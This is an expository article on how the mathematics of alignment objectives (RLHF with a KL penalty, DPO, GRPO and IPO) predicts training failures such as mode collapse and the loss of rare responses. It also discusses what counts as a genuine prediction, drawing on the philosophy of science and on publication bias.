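# Predicting the Behavioural Failures of Alignment Objectives from Their Mathematics

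## Alignment objectives and what their mathematics contains

An alignment objective is the mathematical quantity that a training stage maximizes or minimizes to make an AI model behave as its developers want. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to assign high probability to the next word in a very large body of text. A model trained only in this way will continue a rude forum post as readily as a careful answer. Further training stages turn it into an assistant, each with an objective such as a helpfulness score or the share of programming tests passed.

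Alignment objectives are short formulas whose consequences can be worked out on paper. Some misbehaviour of trained models follows from the objective in a few lines of algebra. Other misbehaviour surprised the people who trained the models and was derived only later, if at all. This difference matters in practice because a derivation done before training could serve as a warning and would take almost no effort.

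Alignment formulas have changed less than the models, so the mathematics below, which dates mostly from 2017 to 2024, still applies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a standard training sequence: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; reinforcement learning, in which training makes the model's own high-scoring answers more probable; and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own outputs. DeepSeek made no algorithmic changes beyond established practice.

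### Policies, preferences and reward models

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It generates the response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. This probability distribution over responses makes the model a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes fine-tuning in these terms. The probabilities of all responses to a given prompt sum to one, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely.

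Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and people are poor at supplying one directly. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that raters could not give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked for choices between responses instead. The usual unit of data is now a preference pair: a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects such choices to a hidden score $r$:

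$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who wins. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

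The Bradley-Terry model is a rough assumption about how people choose. It implies that the rate of mistakes approaches zero as the gap in quality grows, whereas real raters make mistakes at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. The noise can be much greater. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and with their hired labellers on sentiment only 38% of the time.

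A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that learns to reproduce these choices. Developers train it to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over the preference pairs, which widens the gap between the scores of preferred and dispreferred responses. Its output is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for quality that can differ from actual quality.

### Reward minus a KL penalty

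Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score while staying near a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which this stage of training starts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

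with an average over prompts as well. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when policy and reference model agree, and it grows when the policy puts high probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. It is also asymmetric: swapping the two distributions gives a different number. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

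Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and within the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, the raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or only on the tied responses if several share the top score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) stresses that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

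With the penalty in place, the best policy has an exact formula. Fix a prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and write the objective as one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

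$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. This policy, called the tilted optimum, is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The algebra does not require $y$ to be a single answer, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

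Suppose a prompt asks for a short program and the reference model can give only three responses. Response A is wrong, while B and C are correct but take different approaches. The reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
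| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the weight of each correct response is multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$. The weights become 0.6, 2.22 and 0.74, which sum to 3.56, and dividing each by that sum gives the column in the table. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the probability of the wrong answer falls to nearly zero.

Even this toy case yields predictions. At $\beta = 0.5$ a perfectly trained policy still gives the wrong program one time in six, with nothing broken anywhere in the training. And B is three times as likely as C in every column. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the general rule:

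$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The best solution can therefore lack variety even when many responses are equally good. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the best solution does too, however high the reward.

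Ziegler and colleagues tested whether training reaches this optimum, using a model of 124 million parameters and a known reward for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimal reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After training on two million continuations, the policy was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The continuations were 24 tokens long, and the comparison covered only policies fairly close to the reference model because estimating the optimum farther away required too many samples. The result is good evidence that training moves toward the optimum given by the formula, but it tells us little about how close a large model gets on long answers.

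### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a reward model and then a reinforcement-learning run against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both by reading the tilted optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

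The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of policy and reference model alone. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which training minimizes over the preference pairs:

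$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = w, l$$

Each $\hat r$ is the reward that the policy implies for a response, up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt.

The three-response example confirms the inversion. At $\beta = 0.5$, comparing B with A, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.5 \log(0.62/0.3) - 0.5 \log(0.17/0.6)$. That comes to 1, up to rounding, which is the difference between their rewards. (Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default $\beta$ and 0.5 for summarization, so both columns of the table are realistic.)

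DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences and there is enough data to determine the reward. But RLHF scores responses sampled from the current policy, while the DPO loss uses only the responses in a fixed dataset. The DPO loss also depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each pair, so halving both probabilities leaves the loss unchanged.

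### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a deterministic checker, an approach called verifiable-reward training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers as examples. Developers usually pair this approach with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of a response. The group average replaces a second network, about as large as the policy, that older methods trained to predict the expected score. A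 clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the loss also includes an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, weighted by $\beta$. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct response a much larger advantage if few responses are correct. If 16 of 64 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, for the same reward of 1. If all 64 are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero and so the reward part of the update is zero.

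Some later papers drop parts of the formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) drops the division by the standard deviation and reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a reasoning model for science and mathematics, removes the penalty because the policy and reference model together did not fit into the memory of the two graphics processors used. Without the penalty, the tilted optimum no longer applies. In the example, every policy that avoids response A receives the maximum reward of 1, and the objective alone does not determine how the policy divides its probability between B and C.

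### Three levels of analysis

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may fail to capture what people want, or training may fail to approximate the target. The second failure has more than one cause, so it is useful to distinguish three levels of analysis for an objective.

An optimum-level prediction is derived from the objective's best solution. For RLHF, it requires the reward, the reference model's probabilities and $\beta$, all of which a developer has or can estimate by sampling before the run begins. The prediction does not depend on the network's architecture or the learning rate, so it takes little work and applies to many training setups. But it assumes that the network can represent the optimum and that the optimizer reaches it.

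A dynamics-level prediction comes from the path of the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters. For one preference pair, a step that reduces the DPO loss moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference model. The bracket looks harmless: raise the preferred response, lower the other. But all responses share the same parameters, so a push on one moves the rest, by amounts that depend on the network. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed this path, they needed the vectors by which the model represents each stretch of text and each token, as well as the particular pairs in the dataset. They also had to simplify, treating the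 internal representations of text as if training could adjust each of them freely. The starting point and the optimizer matter too. Dynamics-level analysis is the only recourse where the optimum is not unique, as with B and C once the penalty is gone.

An estimator-level prediction is based on the quantity that the code computes. The code approximates the objective from a finite sample of responses, and the approximation may have a different optimum from the formula in the paper. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that the KL estimate in common implementations of GRPO gives a biased gradient. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) calculate that the original GRPO, without clipping, converges to a policy other than the tilted optimum. The penalty behaves like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from reference model to policy, and dividing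 by the standard deviation alters the reward term. Correcting both recovers the RLHF solution. This kind of analysis depends on implementation details such as the group size, the normalization, the form of the KL estimate, and whether the samples come from the current policy or a slightly older one.

Training data affects the outcome at every level, but the formulas do not contain it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better synthetic tasks and training environments, with the optimization procedure held fixed. Two runs with the same written objective can therefore produce quite different models.

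*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a small model in which all three levels appear. A learner has an old skill and a new one, each a cluster of outputs whose shape it knows exactly, and it adjusts only the share of probability given to the old skill. If it trains by imitation on examples of the new skill alone, the optimal share is zero, and the gradient steadily lowers the share to that value. Reinforcement learning toward a target that includes the old skill has an optimum that retains it. However, a small batch of samples may contain no instance of the old skill, and the update then resembles one from new data only. Mixing stored examples of the old skill into the batches, with suitable weights, prevents this and leaves the optimum unchanged.

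## What counts as predicting a failure in advance

A derivation written after a failure can look as convincing as one written before it, so "prediction" needs a definition. An objective-level prediction is a claim, derived from the objective's formula and facts available before the run starts, that training on that objective will produce a specified misbehaviour. Optimum-level, dynamics-level and estimator-level predictions are all objective-level predictions.

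An after-the-fact explanation may contain the same algebra as a prediction, but someone worked it out only once the failure was known. It can be correct and help with repairs, but it came too late for anyone to anticipate the failure. For example, likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers become less likely during preference training, was observed before it was explained.

A worst-case theorem shows only that a failure is possible, so a forecast of misbehaviour needs an average-case analysis. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, always writing program B is one of the optimal policies. Perfect training can therefore end in a complete loss of variety, but we cannot infer from this how often real runs end that way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a body of work that prioritises accurate average-case predictions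 over rigorous worst-case bounds.

Extrapolating from earlier runs is another kind of prediction. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes prediction by mathematical deduction from prediction by observed regularities. The best-known regularities are scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's final loss to its size, data and computing power. They have held across many orders of magnitude, and few derivations can match that record. But fitting a curve requires measurements of the quantity from earlier runs, so it cannot be used to predict a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen.

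### Novelty in time and novelty in use

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting new results than for accommodating known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that timing adds nothing in itself, because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it, and that ground makes it more credible.

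*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) also rejects timing as the criterion. Astronomers knew about the slow drift of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity, but the drift counts as strong support for the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. On this view, a result supports a theory if a specific version of the theory entails the result and nobody used the result to construct that version. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel.

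Evidence used to fill in a detail of a theory still supports that detail. The wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, so a physicist calculates it from the spacing of bright and dark fringes in an experiment. The fringes support that wavelength for anyone who already accepts the wave theory, but they do not support the wave theory itself. By the same reasoning, Worrall argues that no fossil supports the creationist theory that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them, even though the theory matches every fossil.

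Alignment objectives do fairly well by this standard because their inventors wrote the formulas for other purposes, not to fit the failures. But a theorist can still choose the simplified network, the example dataset and the limit that makes the algebra manageable to fit a known failure. For example, someone who already knows that a probability falls during training can try several simplifications and keep one in which it falls. That failure was used to choose the simplification, so only a different experiment can test the theory.

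Dates also matter in practice, because a derivation first made after a model's release could not have changed its training. They can also help show whether the method is reliable. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person watches 99 coin flips with no visible pattern, recites them, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. The second person's prediction for the last flip is far more credible, because 99 successes are evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange replied with a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. In that case both people are about equally credible, since anyone can see the pattern.

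Derivations range between these two cases. A two-line consequence of the tilted optimum is like the alternating sequence, and is almost as convincing when it is derived after the failure has been observed. Whether the derivation came first matters much more when it rests on several simplifying assumptions that its author was free to choose.

### The argument behind every prediction

A full argument from the algebra of a loss to a claim about a deployed model has three premises, because the algebra alone does not establish the claim. When training maximizes an objective, "loss" means the negative of that objective.

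1. Training reaches low loss, or at least moves toward it.
2. Policies reached in this way show failure F.
3. People use the model in conditions like those in which training computed the loss.

Therefore the deployed model shows F.

Premise 1 fails when training stops too early, as in the shorter run by Ziegler and colleagues, or stalls, as GRPO can when problems are so hard that no sampled answer is right. A failure at the optimum may then not appear until someone trains for longer. Dynamics-level predictions need only the weaker half of the premise, that training moves toward low loss, but the direction of movement can change later in the run.

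Premise 2 is usually the hardest to establish, because many policies may reach the same low loss and the theorist has to show that training arrives at one with the failure. Simon and colleagues list the objective as one of four components of a deep learning system, along with the architecture, the data, and the learning rule with its starting values and settings. They add that it is still unclear how training selects a good function from the enormous number a network can represent, although many theorists suspect a built-in bias toward simple ones. If the optimum is unique, as with a KL-penalized reward, and the network can represent it, the premise follows from the algebra for any run that gets close enough. Otherwise the theorist has to model the other components, and a real network may not behave like the model.

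Premise 3 can fail because users write prompts unlike those in training and companies add system prompts and external tools. In a small medical example from *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained an image classifier to detect breast-cancer metastases in tissue from one Dutch hospital. On new slides from the same hospital it scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained them differently. The drop was modest, but they had to run the test to find that out. Nguyen points out that there is no robust general criterion for deciding when an input lies outside the training distribution, so deciding whether Premise 3 holds often requires judgement. When it is false, the deployed model may behave better or worse than predicted.

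If the predicted failure does not appear, at least one premise is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Worrall illustrates this with Uranus, whose orbit did not match calculations from Newton's theory. The false premise was the assumed number of planets. Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory, worked out what additional planet would explain the orbit, and so predicted Neptune.

Researchers who train language models can at least check each premise separately. The loss curve gives evidence about the first, the model's behaviour on the training prompts gives evidence about the second, and a comparison of those prompts with real use gives evidence about the third. Without these checks, a defender of the derivation can blame a failed prediction on whichever premise is convenient.

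### Five tests

A reader can judge how much a derivation forecast by asking five questions. The three-response example illustrates good answers. Its forecast is that a perfectly trained policy with $\beta = 0.5$ writes the wrong program, A, 17% of the time.

| Test | Answer in the three-response example |
|---|---|
| Which came first, the derivation or the observation? | The derivation; nobody has trained this policy |
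| What inputs did it need beyond the objective? | The reference model's probabilities for A, B and C |
| Did it give the direction, size or onset of the failure? | All three: errors rise with β, pass 10% at β ≈ 0.38 and reach 17% at β = 0.5 |
| Does the remedy it implies remove the failure? | On paper, yes: at β = 0.1 errors nearly vanish |
| Does it also forecast where no failure occurs? | Yes: there are no errors if the reference model never writes A |

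Real forecasts fall short of the ideal. A forecast is weaker if it depends on something nobody can measure until the run is over, such as the gradients late in training. Correctly predicting only the direction of a change is weak evidence, because a guess would be right half the time. Correctly predicting its size or when it starts is stronger evidence, because that is much harder to do by guessing.

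The remedy test helps separate the derived cause from other possible causes. If a derivation traces a failure to one term in the loss, changing that term should remove the failure. The change has to be narrow. A new loss that also slows learning might remove the failure simply because the policy moves less.

The fifth question guards against theories that predict failure everywhere, which will be right whenever failure is common. Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis were false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A theory faces a fairly severe test when it predicts that the same loss will fail on one dataset but not on another.

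### Two hard cases

Suppose a mathematician proves that a certain preference loss makes a model give every prompt the same answer, provided that the model's internal representations of all prompts lie within ten degrees of one another. Nobody measures the angles. Two years later a company trains a model on that loss, and it gives every prompt the same answer. The theorem came first and did not depend on the observation, so it meets both kinds of novelty. But before the run it supported only a conditional claim, because nobody knew whether premise 2 held for a real network. It would have been an objective-level prediction if someone had measured the angles in the starting model before the run and found them small enough. If someone measures them only after the failure, the theorem is a good explanation if they are small and no explanation if they are large.

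Unchecked conditions are common. Nguyen observes that existing theory often does not specify in advance when networks will generalize or stay reliable. A theorem can also depend entirely on one condition. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations in machine learning, describes a paper whose theoretical results turned out to be meaningless because one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion.

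For the second case, suppose a theorist derives that training changes the average length of answers by $a - b$, where $a$ is the pull from raters who like detail and $b$ is the pull from raters who dislike padding. Nobody has measured either. If answers grow longer, the theorist can conclude that $a$ was larger, and if they shrink, that $b$ was. The formula may be true, but it predicts nothing about length, so no observed change could count for or against it. Karl Popper made this complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history, whose followers could adjust their explanations to fit any event.

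The derivation can still be useful. The theorist could estimate $a$ and $b$ from a separate study of the raters and state the expected change before training. Or the theorist could take the difference $a - b$ from one run and use it to forecast the next, if the raters are similar. The first run would fix a number, as the sodium fringes did, and the second would test the theory.

### Why published theories fit their own experiments

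A theory paper in machine learning often presents a derivation beside an experiment that agrees with it, but readers cannot see how many versions of either the researchers tried. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a common form of this problem, in which researchers test various ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. Psychologists call the general practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr's original definition, quoted in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023), also includes presenting the hypothesis as if it had come before the results.

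This kind of selection can be large. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which journals decide whether to publish before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. In machine learning, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on solving the equations of fluid flow. In that review, 93% of the articles claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. The incentives in alignment theory are similar, though neither study measured selection there.

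*Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025) gives a simple model of why it matters whether theorists choose an idea before or after seeing the data. Each idea $i$ has a true quality $\mu_i$, but researchers observe only $\hat\mu_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Good theories tend to identify better ideas, bad theories give no information about which ideas are better, and journals publish only when the chosen idea's measured quality exceeds a threshold. If theorists must choose before seeing the data, those with good theories clear the threshold more often. If they see the data first, those with bad theories can choose whichever idea measured best, and so clear the threshold at least as often as those with good theories. In an alignment paper, the theorist might be choosing among simplified networks or datasets.

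Chen nevertheless concludes that theorizing after seeing the data is usually the better way to find good ideas, because the data also improve the theory. This is a fair defence of using after-the-fact explanations to repair a known failure, but it is no reason to trust the same theorist's forecast of a failure that nobody has observed.

Later correction is weak as well because, according to *Position*, machine-learning conferences have no clear place for refutations. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends declaring a study's plan before carrying it out, so that readers can tell planned analyses from later ones and notice unreported null results. For an alignment objective, this would mean publishing the derivation, the measured inputs and the expected size of the failure before training begins.

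## Unanimous preferences and the limits of DPO's KL penalty

In DPO, as in RLHF, the coefficient $\beta$ is meant to control how far the policy moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that $\beta$ loses this control when one response is always preferred to another. The optimal DPO policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$.

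Suppose raters compare responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ many times and choose $y_1$ in a fraction $p$ of cases. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between the two implied rewards, $\hat r_1 - \hat r_2$. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The implied reward gap is the log-odds of winning. But $\Delta$ is also $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the two responses under the policy, and so

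$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Win rate of $y_1$ | Odds of winning | Factor at β = 0.5 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | about 3.5 billion |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At a 90% win rate and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $9^{10}$. A larger $\beta$ makes it much smaller. At a 100% win rate, the odds are infinite, so no value of $\beta$ makes the factor finite.

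People seldom agree perfectly, but a dataset can easily make it look as if they do. If each pair has only one label, the observed win rate is always 100%. Even with three labels per pair, a response that people prefer 80% of the time will produce a unanimous result about half the time. With one label, the worse response in such a pair wins one time in five, and the optimal solution on that data then gives the better response zero probability.

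In principle, RLHF has the same problem, since a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would give infinite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models underfit such labels, partly because developers regularize them, and that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model, though they did not measure the effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

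Their experiments were very small. In one, they compared each pair among three responses once, which gave a consistent ranking, and trained a policy with one adjustable number per response for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every $\beta$ they tried. They never used more than four responses and left language models to future work, so the derivation did not draw on language-model results. It needs only the labels as input, and it also implies that the failure will not occur on pairs whose labels disagree.

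### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds slightly more to the log-odds than raising it from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the plain probability of winning, minus the usual KL penalty. For a dataset of pairs this leads to a squared loss:

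$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the gap widens, while the IPO loss starts to rise once the gap passes its target of $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and one always wins. IPO's best policy then gives the winner a probability of 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 73% at $\beta = 0.5$, while DPO's best policy gives it 100% at both values.

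IPO has a mixed record on language models. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) both compare IPO with DPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat those of a baseline, and MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions with ten options each.

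| Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (Yang and colleagues) | 25.1% | 20.4% |
| Arena-Hard (Yang and colleagues) | 28.9% | 26.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, after training on general preference data (Gopalan and colleagues) | 27.1% | 31.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, after training on MMLU-Pro questions (Gopalan and colleagues) | 46.6% | 47.2% |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization with both losses in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so a finite target did not prevent it. But these results concern answer quality and do not show how much probability the losing responses kept. IPO may well fix the failure its inventors derived and still not make models noticeably better.

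### Responses absent from the data

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair, so the best policy is almost never unique. Training can therefore move probability from both responses to a third that no rater has seen.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) proves that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize it. In the paper's counterexample, the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probability 0.5 each and $y_3$ zero, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which $y_1$ is preferred to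 $y_2$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $y_2$ has zero probability, so a policy that writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time is optimal. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because the tilted optimum gives zero probability to any response the reference model never writes.

This is a worst-case result. If each response had its own adjustable weight, gradient descent from the reference model would never raise the probability of $y_3$ above zero. Xu and colleagues tested shared weights by training small networks on eight prompts and eight responses, with preference data for only some pairs. DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23 for one response absent from the data, while PPO kept such responses rare.

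They then trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a dataset of safety preferences. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. They suspected that DPO did worse because the starting model's answers were too unlike those in the dataset. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, which supports that explanation. Removing the pairs in which both answers had the same safety label then raised it to 95.8%, so noisy or irrelevant comparisons also accounted for much of the gap.

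The most dramatic result came from competitive programming, with a 34-billion-parameter model. With ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 samples, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. After DPO, it wrote many meaningless fragments of code, the sort of unseen response that the DPO loss fails to exclude. The comparison was uneven, though, because PPO training tested the model's new programs against test cases, while DPO training used only a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

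### Conditional equivalence

RLHF's optimal policy can still give the worse of two responses a higher probability if the reward term in its log-odds (the reward gap divided by $\beta$) is too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. Suppose the reference model makes the better response a hundred times less likely than the other, a log-odds of −4.6, and the reward term adds 4. The better response is still less likely, with odds of about 0.55 to 1. This happens because the RLHF objective trades reward against staying near the reference model.

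Yang and colleagues state a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens for any pair in the dataset. They checked the condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, and it failed for 45.5% of pairs.

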